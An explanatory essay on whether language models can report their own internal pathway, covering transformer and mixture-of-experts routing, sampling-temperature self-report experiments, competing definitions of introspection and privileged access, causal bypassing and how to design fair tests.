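# Can language models report their own routing or computational pathway?

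## What a model's pathway consists of and what a report can draw on

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Software splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which every token passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A model's computational pathway is the set of internal steps that produced a given output, that is, which components mattered for that output and how.

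Anyone who runs an open model can record these steps, but it is much less clear whether the model can describe them when a user asks in ordinary words. It will certainly give an answer. Its training texts include a great deal about transformers, so it can write a fluent paragraph on layers and attention without any information about the run in question. To tell such a paragraph from a real report, a reader has to know what a pathway contains and which parts of it the model can draw on when it replies.

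### One token's way through the network

If the word "bank" in "she sat on the river bank" is a single token, the network starts by looking up a vector for it, which is a list of numbers. The list has 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 24 layers, according to *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026). Every component then adds its output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

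Each layer adds twice. The first addition comes from attention, the only step in which tokens affect one another. A layer has many attention heads running in parallel (64 in GPT-OSS-20B), and each head works with three short vectors per token. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains them this way: the query represents what a position seeks, the key what it offers, and the value the content that it passes on. To update "bank", a head compares the query of "bank" with the key of every token up to and including "bank", and the softmax function turns the results into attention weights. In the formula that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give, the weight that token i puts on token j comes to

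aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where q and k are query and key vectors, d is the number of entries in a key, and m runs over all tokens up to i. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √d, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to 1, so more weight on one token means less on the others. The head then mixes the value vectors in these proportions and adds the result to the residual stream of "bank". With most of the weight on "river", the vector for "bank" now carries something of "river". (A large weight does not prove a large influence. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, the weight alone ignores how long the vector is that it multiplies.)

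The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, which handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to get the neuron activations, and multiplies these by another matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts these into probabilities.

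Many recent models replace the feed-forward block with a mixture of experts (MoE): many small feed-forward networks side by side, the "experts", of which each token uses only a few. A router picks them. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, write out the standard version. For a token with vector x, the router computes one score per expert,

s = Wx + b

with a learned matrix W and a learned offset b. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and gives each of them a share

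gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where j runs over the chosen experts only. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its share. With k = 2 and scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, the first two experts run with shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do not run at all.

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Always on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
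| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | none |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 |

The router chooses experts separately for each token in every MoE layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers and uses 8 experts in each, which makes 384 expert selections per token. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, stress that the same word can take different routes in different contexts, and that nobody designs an expert to be "the code expert" or "the reasoning expert". Any specialisation develops during training. So when a user asks "which expert answered me?", there is no single expert to name.

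Attention weights, activations and chosen experts all change with the input, but a standard transformer runs every layer, and every head in it, on every token. The literal answer to "Which layers did you use?" is therefore always "all of them". The question is only interesting if it means which layers mattered, that is, which ones would have changed the answer if they had been altered.

The question applies literally to some models. Early-exit models stop at an intermediate layer once the prediction looks settled. *Enable Fast Prefill Optimization* (LucasWilkinson, 2026) added an option to vLLM, a program for serving models, that makes some layers of Google's small Gemma 4 models skip the prompt and run only on the tokens the model generates. Whether those layers processed the user's question then depends on a server setting that cannot be inferred from the conversation.

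### Where a report can come from

Suppose the model has finished its sentence and the user asks which experts handled "bank". The model generates its reply token by token in new passes through the same network, each with its own routes and attention weights. The pass that handled "bank" is over. Anything true in the reply has to come from one of four places.

The most obvious source for a report is the model's training text. These texts explain what layers and routers are, and they may describe the model's relatives. They can hardly describe the model itself, since they are mostly written before it exists. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives January 2025 as the cutoff for the pre-training data, well before the model came out. For facts about itself, a model depends on what the developer adds later, and developers curate this material. Google DeepMind, for example, removed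 "mistaken self-identification data" from the examples used in the later stages of training. A Gemma model that correctly says it has 128 experts is reciting a fact it learned, and the answer would be just as correct if its router were malfunctioning.

A report can also draw on the visible conversation. A reader who sees "river bank" can guess that "river" strongly affected how the model processed "bank". The guess may well be right, but any outsider with the same text can make it.

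A model can also repeat the computation. When a user asks which words in the context mattered, the network can weigh them again and report the new result. This will often match the old result, since the same network computes nearly the same thing on the same text, but routing can differ noticeably. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one piece of software, then fed the finished texts to the same model in another. About 10% of the router decisions changed, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. Both programs used the same formulas, but rounding errors depend on the order of the additions, and when two experts nearly tie for the last place, a rounding error can decide which one runs. The text and weights therefore don't fully determine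 the route, so a researcher who wants to grade a model's report about its routing has to log the route during the run itself, because a later reconstruction will contain errors.

A report can also draw on stored activations. To avoid repeating work, the software keeps the keys and values of all past tokens at each layer in the KV cache (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026), and later tokens draw on them through attention. An earlier internal event that left no trace in the text can influence the reply only through this cache. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a test that isolates this route. The experimenters altered layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processed a first exchange with prewritten wording, then removed the alteration and asked the model about it. A correct answer that depends on the alteration can only have come through the stored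 keys and values.

The cache records little of the pathway, though. It holds no queries, attention weights, router scores or expert numbers. If expert 17 processed "bank", its output was added to the residual stream, and the next layer computed keys and values from the sum. To name expert 17 later, the network would have to identify it from that contribution. Ma and colleagues store the router's choices next to the KV cache, but they feed them to the training software, which replays the same routes. The model has no input through which it could look them up. If a provider drops the cache between two messages and processes the conversation again, traces from the new run replace even those left in the cache.

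### Which internal values can reach a report

The transformer's structure strictly limits how later tokens can use the stored traces. Attention in layer 10, for example, reads the residual stream as it stood after layer 9, for the current token and all earlier ones. A value written at token t in layer l is therefore available to later tokens only in layer l + 1 and above. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) described this as a weakness of the design, because the lower layers cannot use the higher-level results already computed for past tokens.

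A model with four layers shows what follows.

| Value written at token t in | Layers that can read it at later tokens |
| --- | --- |
| layer 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| layer 2 | 3 and 4 |
| layer 3 | 4 |
| layer 4 | none |

Suppose the user asks about "bank" a few words later. A head in layer 2 can retrieve a value from layer 1, layer 3 can combine it with the question, and layer 4 can turn the result into a word. For a value from layer 3, only layer 4 is left, with one round of attention to retrieve the value and one feed-forward block to convert it into a form that can be put into words before the model produces its next word. Passing the value through the tokens in between doesn't help, because each transfer moves it up at least one more layer.

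Values from layer 4 reach later tokens only through the word that the model chose. The word goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so all four layers can work with it, but it carries very little information. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, put its capacity at about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Listing one token's experts across the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up to about 1,900 bits, because eight experts out of 128 can form about 1.4 trillion different sets in each layer. If a different expert in the last layer would have led to the same word, no later token contains any trace of which expert ran. If it would have led to a different word, the trace is the word itself, which the user can also see. At most, the model is better at interpreting that word, and whether models have any such privileged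 access (knowing something about themselves better than an outsider with the same text and comparable means) is an open question.

This limit has measurable effects. Fan and colleagues trained transformers to track three variables through 100 simple program statements. Each update moves the current value up a layer, until no layers remain. The model got 33.7% right with four layers and 47.4% with eight. A redesigned transformer, whose lower layers could use results from higher layers at earlier tokens, got 99.1%. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which models answering two-step questions sometimes completed the first step too late for the remaining layers to do the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures. Neither experiment tested self-report, but reporting a late-layer value requires the same kind of access, and researchers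 have also measured self-report failures on late-layer signals.

Real models are often more restrictive than the toy. In GPT-OSS-20B, every other layer attends only to the last 128 tokens, so half the layers cannot attend directly to the original token if the question comes much later than that. Some models also save memory by having later layers reuse the keys and values of earlier ones, which Raschka calls cross-layer KV sharing. In Gemma 4 E2B, 20 of the 35 layers do this, and the blog post *Gemma 4* (2026) specifies that these are the last layers, so only the first 15 compute their own keys and values. Layer 15 computes its keys and values from the output of layer 14, so the outputs of layers 15 to 35, 21 layers in all, are in the same position as the output of layer 4 in the toy.

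The limit applies to reading a value, but a model can correctly report a value it has not read. A last-layer activation depends on lower-layer activations at the same token, which later tokens can still access. Later tokens also compute their own last-layer activations, which may be similar. A correct report of an earlier token's last-layer activation therefore suggests that the model inferred the value or repeated the computation.

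Models can also be built without the limit. Tirosh and colleagues propose a design that feeds a summary of the output probabilities back into the model together with each chosen word. On a task that requires tracking a state over 12 steps, a two-layer model of this kind scored 100%, while an ordinary two-layer transformer performed at chance. They have trained such models with up to 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

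### When the service picks the model

"Routing" can also mean using a separate program to choose which of several complete models behind one chat window answers. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in August 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model, when it was a set of cheaper and more expensive models with a router in front. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing another switch between models for sensitive and emotional conversations. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that this switch works message by message and promised that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." According to The Decoder, users could notice the switch only by asking.

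If ChatGPT works as promised, a model is correctly reporting a routing decision. But the service makes that decision outside the network, before the chosen model receives any text, and the model contains no trace of the alternatives. It can still give the right name if the service writes that name into the hidden instructions at the top of the conversation, or if the developer taught it the name in training. Turley did not say which method OpenAI uses. In both cases the name comes with the model, so the answer would be just as correct if the service picked models at random. Outsiders relied on other evidence to establish that the switch existed. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an independent write-up, credits the discovery to telemetry data from the service.

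Automatic switching has become less prominent since then. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. In March it moved automatic switching between quick and slower answers into a settings menu, according to a release note reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). By late October, users chose the model and the thinking level themselves, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT still automatically switches subscribers to the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, and those who hit a limit on thinking may get "another available model". The help page does not repeat the promise that ChatGPT will name the active model.

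In a forum post titled *All my GPT-5.6 windows reverted to 5.5 Thinking for 3 days*, a subscriber complained that every chat set to GPT-5.6 now identified itself as GPT-5.5 Thinking, and concluded that OpenAI was routing the account to the older model. It may have been, but an outdated line in the hidden instructions would produce the same replies from GPT-5.6. Telling the two apart would require OpenAI's server logs.

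## Sampling temperature and the meaning of privileged access

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each next token. In 2025, two groups of researchers asked whether a model can tell if its own temperature is high or low, and they disagreed about what a correct answer would mean. Although the setting itself is minor, it is a good test case for rival definitions of privileged access because the experimenter knows its true value and can trace every step by which it could influence the reply.

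### What temperature does to a text

Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, gives the rule. The probability of picking token i is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

where uᵢ is the network's score for token i, T is the temperature, and j runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Lower temperatures favour the top candidates, and higher ones give unlikely words more of a chance. For three candidate words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the effect looks like this:

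| Temperature | Probabilities of the three words | Average score of the words picked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.56, 0.29, 0.15 | 1.41 |

The software divides the logits by the temperature T after the last layer, so no layer receives T as an input. If the software forced a model to write the same sentence about elephants at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, every activation would be identical in the two runs, apart from rounding errors, until sampling resumed. Temperature can therefore affect a later report only through the sampled words, which the user can also read.

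A reader who knows how the model scored the words can estimate the temperature from a long text. If the picked words in the toy example have an average score of 1.41, the best estimate of the temperature is 1.5. Mikhaylovskiy's method does the same for real texts. It adds up the scores of the words that appear and finds the temperature at which the expected sum equals that total. He had each of about 30 small and medium-sized models write ten texts of 200 tokens at each of 25 temperatures. Estimates based on the scores of the model that wrote the text were usually close, except at very low and very high temperatures.

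A model's temperature can also be estimated from another model's probabilities. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families estimated one another's temperatures reasonably well, and did best within their own family. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tended to guess too high, and when a Gemma or Phi model was involved, the estimates often had little correlation with the actual temperature. So a model could have an advantage in judging its own temperature without any internal access to it, because its own probabilities are the right ones for judging its own text, and anyone who downloads a copy of the model can use the same probabilities.

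### One self-report, two verdicts

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini Pro 1.0, an older Google model, to estimate its sampling temperature. A simple request mostly failed. The model usually responded that it had none, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. Telling it that it was a language model with such a parameter helped only sometimes. Having it produce some evidence first worked better. They had it write a short sentence about elephants, then a paragraph on whether the temperature was high or low "given the sentence you wrote", and finally a single word, HIGH or LOW.

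At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. Both answers are correct, but they are only illustrations. Comșa and Shanahan did not measure accuracy, and they mention that the model sometimes answered incorrectly.

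They think a correct answer of this kind deserves to be called introspection. Under their "lightweight" definition, an introspective self-report must correctly describe some state or mechanism inside the model, and a causal process must connect that state or mechanism to the report. Here the temperature shapes the sentence, and the model reaches its verdict by reasoning about the sentence. They contrast this with a case in which a newer Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants, then described its "creative process" and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Nothing in the model corresponds to reading aloud, so it was most likely imitating how people write about writing.

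Comșa and Shanahan accept introspection that relies on the model's own text, because some philosophers and psychologists think people work out their own mental states much as they work out other people's, by interpreting behavior. The text could also be in a hidden chain of thought, where it would look more like an inner monologue.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the reading. If he then correctly says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and was caused by his body temperature, but he has not introspected, because anyone in the room could read the same thermometer. In their view, hiding the text in a monologue doesn't make a model's report introspective either, since an outsider can also prompt the model and judge what it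 writes.

They ran two experiments in June 2025 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first varied the elephant prompt in two ways. It asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence, and the subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which gave 567 responses per model. All four models nearly always answered HIGH when asked for a crazy sentence and LOW when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

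The second experiment used only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above, and compared three ways of judging whether the temperature was low or high. In self-reflection, the model judged its own temperature in the same response as the sentence. The other two methods were predictions from the text. Either the same model in a fresh context or a different model saw the prompt details and the sentence, presented as the work of an unnamed model. Guessing would be right about half the time, since six of the selected settings were low and six were high. Neither self-reflection nor prediction from the text did better than guessing, and self-reflection had no advantage over prediction by a different model.

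This result is weaker than it may seem, because nobody could infer the temperature from these sentences. The tie between insiders and outsiders therefore doesn't show whether insiders would do better where the temperature can be inferred. Two-thirds of the prompts also asked for a style that misleads the judge at half of the settings. And the models differed from the original, which Comșa and Shanahan chose because its output varied more with temperature than Gemini Pro 1.5's. The experiments do establish that a few correct examples mean little, because a prompt for a factual sentence yields LOW at any temperature.

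Later summaries have blurred this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, fairly lists the lack of a self-advantage as evidence against privileged access. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) states that an outside model given the same text "can infer the temperature", which the outside model could not do in the second experiment.

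### Better than whom, and at what cost

Song and colleagues define introspection in AI as any process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than a third party could with equal or less computation and no special knowledge of the situation. The process need not be perfectly reliable. The temperature report doesn't meet this definition, because an outsider can have the model write a sentence and judge that sentence with no more computation.

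The definition would hardly work if it ignored how much effort an outsider needs. Unless someone intervenes, a model's text and weights determine its activations, apart from rounding errors. An outsider with a copy of the weights could in principle run the text again and measure everything, so no internal state would be strictly private. When the definition takes effort into account, a model has privileged access if it can simply report what an outsider would need laborious probing to find out.

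This definition is difficult to apply to the computational pathway for two reasons. First, no experiment can test a model against "any process", so a study can only show that the model beats the outsiders it was compared with. Second, Song and colleagues suggest that a shortcut to the value of a single neuron intuitively wouldn't count as introspection, because the state is too low-level, and that the definition could be amended to exclude such cases. That amendment would rule out most questions about experts and attention heads by stipulation, so the original definition is more useful for those questions.

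Aoki and colleagues drop the comparison of resources. In their definition, a model has "strict privileged access" to a quantity if an outside observer who knows only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it, and if the model can access it because its internal states encode it. They count the sampling process among those internal states. The temperature report fails this definition for both short and long texts. With a short sentence, the outside models couldn't recover the temperature, but neither could the model that wrote it. With 200 tokens, Mikhaylovskiy's calculation often recovers the temperature from the text alone, so it no longer meets the first condition.

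A third formulation, in Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), excludes the temperature case. Its internality criterion requires that the state's influence on the report not pass through the model's sampled outputs, and temperature can influence the report only through those outputs.

### Reports about a state and reports caused by it

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. They phrase the privileged access condition as a requirement that the answer not be recoverable from the input alone. But a language model uses hidden states for everything it does. When it labels a film review as positive, it is reading out its own activations, and nobody calls that introspection. So they also require the report to come from a second-order representation, an internal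 state that is about another internal state and doesn't merely vary with it.

They explain the difference with a comparison to programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Transformers plainly do the first, but it is an open question whether they ever do anything like the second.

Their counterexample is a simple rule. Suppose that altering a model's activations tends to make the activation vector longer, and that a mechanism in the network prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length exceeds a threshold. The reports would be accurate, and the altered state would cause them without going through the text. Yet the mechanism only detects length and prints a fixed sentence. From the reports alone, nobody could distinguish it from a mechanism that really monitors the model's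 processing.

| Definition | Temperature judged from a sentence | The threshold rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comșa and Shanahan | passes when the report is accurate and the temperature caused it | passes |
| Song and colleagues | fails | passes if outsiders can't detect the alteration as cheaply |
| Aoki and colleagues | fails | passes if the alteration doesn't show in the text |
| Singh and colleagues | fails | fails |

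Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, but they list three kinds of evidence that would help. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it as information about the processing, for example to express more doubt. It should also be separable from the cue that triggers it. If that cue is vector length, an experimenter can check this by testing unaltered vectors that are long and altered vectors that aren't.

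One can reply that a functional notion is enough for practical purposes. A user who wants to know which experts processed a word needs a report that is accurate, depends on the routing and takes fewer resources than logging it. It doesn't matter to that user whether the model represents its routing *as* routing. Tang, Kim and colleagues also start with a modest target in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), where they regard understanding how models report simple internal signals as a minimal prerequisite for studying more complex introspection. Singh and colleagues don't really deny this. They grant that the researchers they criticise define their targets functionally, but object to the stronger reading that a phrase like "introspective awareness" invites.

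I think the functional reply succeeds for questions about the pathway, but the threshold rule is useful only as long as vector length correlates with alteration. If a harmless prompt also produces long vectors, the rule raises false alarms and misleads users who trust it. The evidence that Singh and colleagues ask for is therefore useful even to someone with no interest in the philosophy, because it shows how far we can trust a report outside the test conditions.

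### Correct reports that bypass the state

A report can also be correct without depending on the state it describes. If a model writes a factual sentence at a temperature of 0.2 and then reports its temperature as LOW, the report is correct, but the model would very probably have given the same answer at 1.8. Morris and Plunkett named a general form of this problem "causal bypassing" in a November 2025 forum post, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Researchers often change something inside a model and check whether its self-report changes to match. A match does not establish that the new state caused the new report, because the intervention may have caused each separately.

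One of their examples is a model fine-tuned to take risks. The training may also have separately taught it to say "I am risk-seeking", in which case it would keep saying so even if it stopped taking risks. Similarly, a hint in a prompt can affect the model's reasoning and also make it mention the hint, without the mention being caused by the effect on its reasoning. Or a researcher might add a vector for "bread" to the activations, and the model might say it is thinking about bread because the vector makes it talk about bread.

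Tang and colleagues use a broader definition that doesn't require an intervention. They say a causal bypass occurs when the report relies on signals that merely correlate with its subject. This definition fits routing well. For example, if expert 17 usually handles words about rivers, a model trained to name its experts could learn to say "17" whenever the text mentions a river. It would score well, but it would still say "17" if someone forced those words through expert 40. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on correct reports leads to bypasses, and that training on deliberately altered values makes the reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

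Morris and Plunkett's remedy is to find an intervention that changes an internal state but cannot plausibly produce a correct report except through that state. They thought that asking a model *whether* someone had injected a concept came close, since a vector for "bread" has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. A commenter disagreed, comparing the model to a playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work the word "aardvark" into his play. If he is writing a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether she feels anything, he will have her say yes so that she can go on to say she sees an aardvark. A model pushed towards "bread" might likewise say yes to the injection question because that answer lets it mention bread next.

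Lindsey then tried a prompt that also let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and got similar results. This makes the aardvark explanation less likely, since the model could now talk about the concept just as easily after answering "no". The commenter accepted the result as decent evidence but still wanted more experiments. Such tests are more convincing when researchers can change one state without affecting others, and current methods are fairly imprecise.

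Bypasses matter in practice because training can't supply a ready-made fact about every situation a model may meet. Morris and Plunkett argue that a report that depends on the state itself is more likely to stay correct in unfamiliar situations, where a developer would most want to rely on it.

### Controls for a fair test

The simplest control is a text-only observer, a second model or a person who is given the same text and asked the same question. If the observer does as well as the model, the model's score is not evidence of privileged access, though the model may still have a private signal that it uses badly or that happens to agree with the text. If the model does better, the reason may only be that the observer read the text poorly or didn't know the model's habits. The control can also miss a real advantage when the two models are alike. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes such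 a case in judgements of whether an answer is correct. An advantage on factual questions appeared only when the comparison was restricted to questions on which the models disagreed.

A model might predict its own behaviour better than an observer model does only because the observer hasn't learned the first model's habits. To test this, researchers can train the observer on examples of the first model's behaviour, as Binder and colleagues did in *Looking Inward*. If the first model still predicts itself better, the examples alone don't explain its advantage, at least for that observer and that amount of training. But every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in training data or learning biases could give a model this advantage without introspection. Researchers therefore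 also need to measure how similar the two models are, and ideally include a very similar model as an observer.

When a model is asked about a value computed from its activations, researchers can train a simple classifier to predict that value from the input alone. Singh and colleagues gave their classifier only the vectors that the network looks up before its first layer, and it matched the models on two tasks that others had taken as evidence of introspection. Such a match shows that the task doesn't require access to later layers, but not how the model solved it or whether a better version of the task would have the same flaw. A classifier that does badly proves less, because a more powerful one might find the answer in the same text.

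**An intervention with the text held fixed.** All three of these controls leave open the possibility that a cleverer reader would have found the answer in the text. A researcher can close this gap by changing an internal value while every visible word stays the same. No reader, however clever, can then tell the altered run from the normal one, provided that the alteration doesn't change any words before the report. (Aoki and colleagues apply the same idea to control. Their models repeat one prescribed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score computed from their activations, without being told what it measures.)

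A model that passes such a test has used something other than the text. Its report may still have come through a causal bypass, or the model may have detected that something was odd without identifying what had changed. An altered activation may also be much easier to detect than the signals that arise in normal processing, which are what a user asks about.

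## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether an MoE model can name, predict or compare the experts it used. Tang and colleagues came closest by training models to report neuron activations, attention weights and other low-level values, but they did not include expert choices. The gap is a little surprising, since software can log every routing decision, giving researchers a complete record to check a model's reports against. A fair test is still hard to design, because expert numbers are arbitrary and a good part of the route can be predicted from the text alone.

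### Why an untrained model cannot know expert numbers

An expert's number is only its position in a list. For example, a layer might have four experts with router scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, and run the two with the highest scores. If an engineer swaps experts 1 and 4 in the model file, along with the matching rows of the router, the same two networks run and are mixed in the same proportions, so every output stays the same. But the log now lists experts 4 and 2 instead of 1 and 2. If before the swap the model answered "1 and 2" when asked which experts ran, it will give the same answer afterward, even though the expert now numbered 1 did not run.

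The same holds for every possible renumbering. Suppose that 8 of 128 experts run and the model names eight numbers. Each of those numbers belongs to a running expert in 8/128 of all renumberings, so the model gets 8 × 8/128 = 0.5 right on average, the same as random guessing.

Ordinary training can't help, because it treats all numberings alike. The random starting values determine which expert ends up as number 17, and nothing in the training text depends on that number. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) proves a related result for a simpler design in which every expert runs on every token. Under certain technical conditions, two sets of weights that compute the same function have the same experts, though possibly numbered differently.

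Fine-tuning on routing logs can teach a model how its experts are numbered, but that knowledge becomes outdated if the provider renumbers them. A provider may have reason to do so. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) suggests renumbering experts periodically to defend against eavesdroppers who infer private text from routes.

Rounding complicates the argument slightly. Software adds the experts' outputs in some order, and at limited precision the order affects the sum. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) traces such differences into later routing and the generated text. Renumbering the experts could therefore change a few words if it changed the order of addition, but ordinary training does not reward the model for working out the experts' numbers from rounding errors.

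An untrained model can also score well by luck. In one coding experiment with a 256-expert model, expert 132 ran on 67% of the tokens in layer 14, where chance would be 3%. A model that always answered "132" would seem well informed about that layer. Researchers can detect such luck by randomly shuffling the expert numbers in the log many times and averaging the scores. This doesn't require rerunning the experiment.

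Relational questions avoid the problem, because renumbering the experts doesn't change their answers. Examples are whether two tokens shared an expert in layer 20, and whether the last expert selected barely outscored the next one. A model that hasn't been trained to report its routing could in principle answer such questions, although nothing in its training has taught it to connect the words "share an expert" with anything in its activations. If the router picked 8 of 128 experts at random, two tokens would share at least one in a given layer 41% of the time, and would almost certainly share one somewhere across 48 layers. It is therefore better to ask which of two pairs of tokens had more experts in common in a particular layer.

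### What routing depends on

The router multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and mostly the same experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves a bound to this effect and confirms it in five models. Tokens with very different vectors can also get the same experts. A token's vector at first depends only on the token itself and picks up context layer by layer, so the word should decide the route in early layers and context should matter more in later ones. In the first layer of GPT-OSS-20B, "apple" got largely the same experts in an everyday context as in a coding context, and the overlap shrank in later layers.

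In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) compared the experts chosen for matching and differing tokens. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which chooses 8 of 256 experts, write 851 versions of a C sorting function from a single prompt, then aligned the versions that compiled to identical machine instructions. Where two versions had the same token, their expert sets shared roughly seven of eight experts in the first layer and six in layer 20. Where the tokens differed, the sets shared about one expert in the first layer and about three in layer 14, compared with 0.25 expected by chance.

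The overlap also fell as the surrounding text diverged. When the model wrote two different programs from the same starting point, identical tokens shared nearly six experts just after the programs diverged and between three and four after 200 more tokens.

Routing also depends on meaning. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) replaced a word in a fixed context with similar or dissimilar words and found that expert overlap was greater when the meanings were closer. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) reports that even the routing of the marker that ends a reply varies with the preceding text. In a Qwen model, the experts chosen for this marker differed enough to distinguish ten random problems almost perfectly.

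Broad topic predicts routing less well. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B on about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and program code. Most experts received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the total. An earlier study of Mixtral found a similar pattern and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic.

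To look for finer patterns, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, many of which have a recognisable meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted their descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single speciality would have all 20 in one group. In layer 20, each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with 16.6 for a random assignment. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

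*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. It reports a Java expert, a front-end web expert and a geometry expert in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Of the features that the Java expert mainly drives, 86.7% concern Java, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from the other experts.

Lasy and colleagues studied when the router selects an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues, using different models, studied what an expert contributes once it runs. Zhuo and colleagues found that contributions were far more concentrated than the router's shares. In layer 30, the largest router share averaged 23%, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the total. An expert can thus run in many contexts and add little in most of them. Zhuo and colleagues also found an expert with two unrelated themes, coding algorithms and physical fitness, so the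 disagreement between the studies is partly one of emphasis.

This matters for self-report because "Which expert handled this word?" can refer to the expert with the largest share or the one that contributed most, and the two may differ. Researchers have to specify which they mean when they design a test. The set of chosen experts is easier to test against because software can log it directly.

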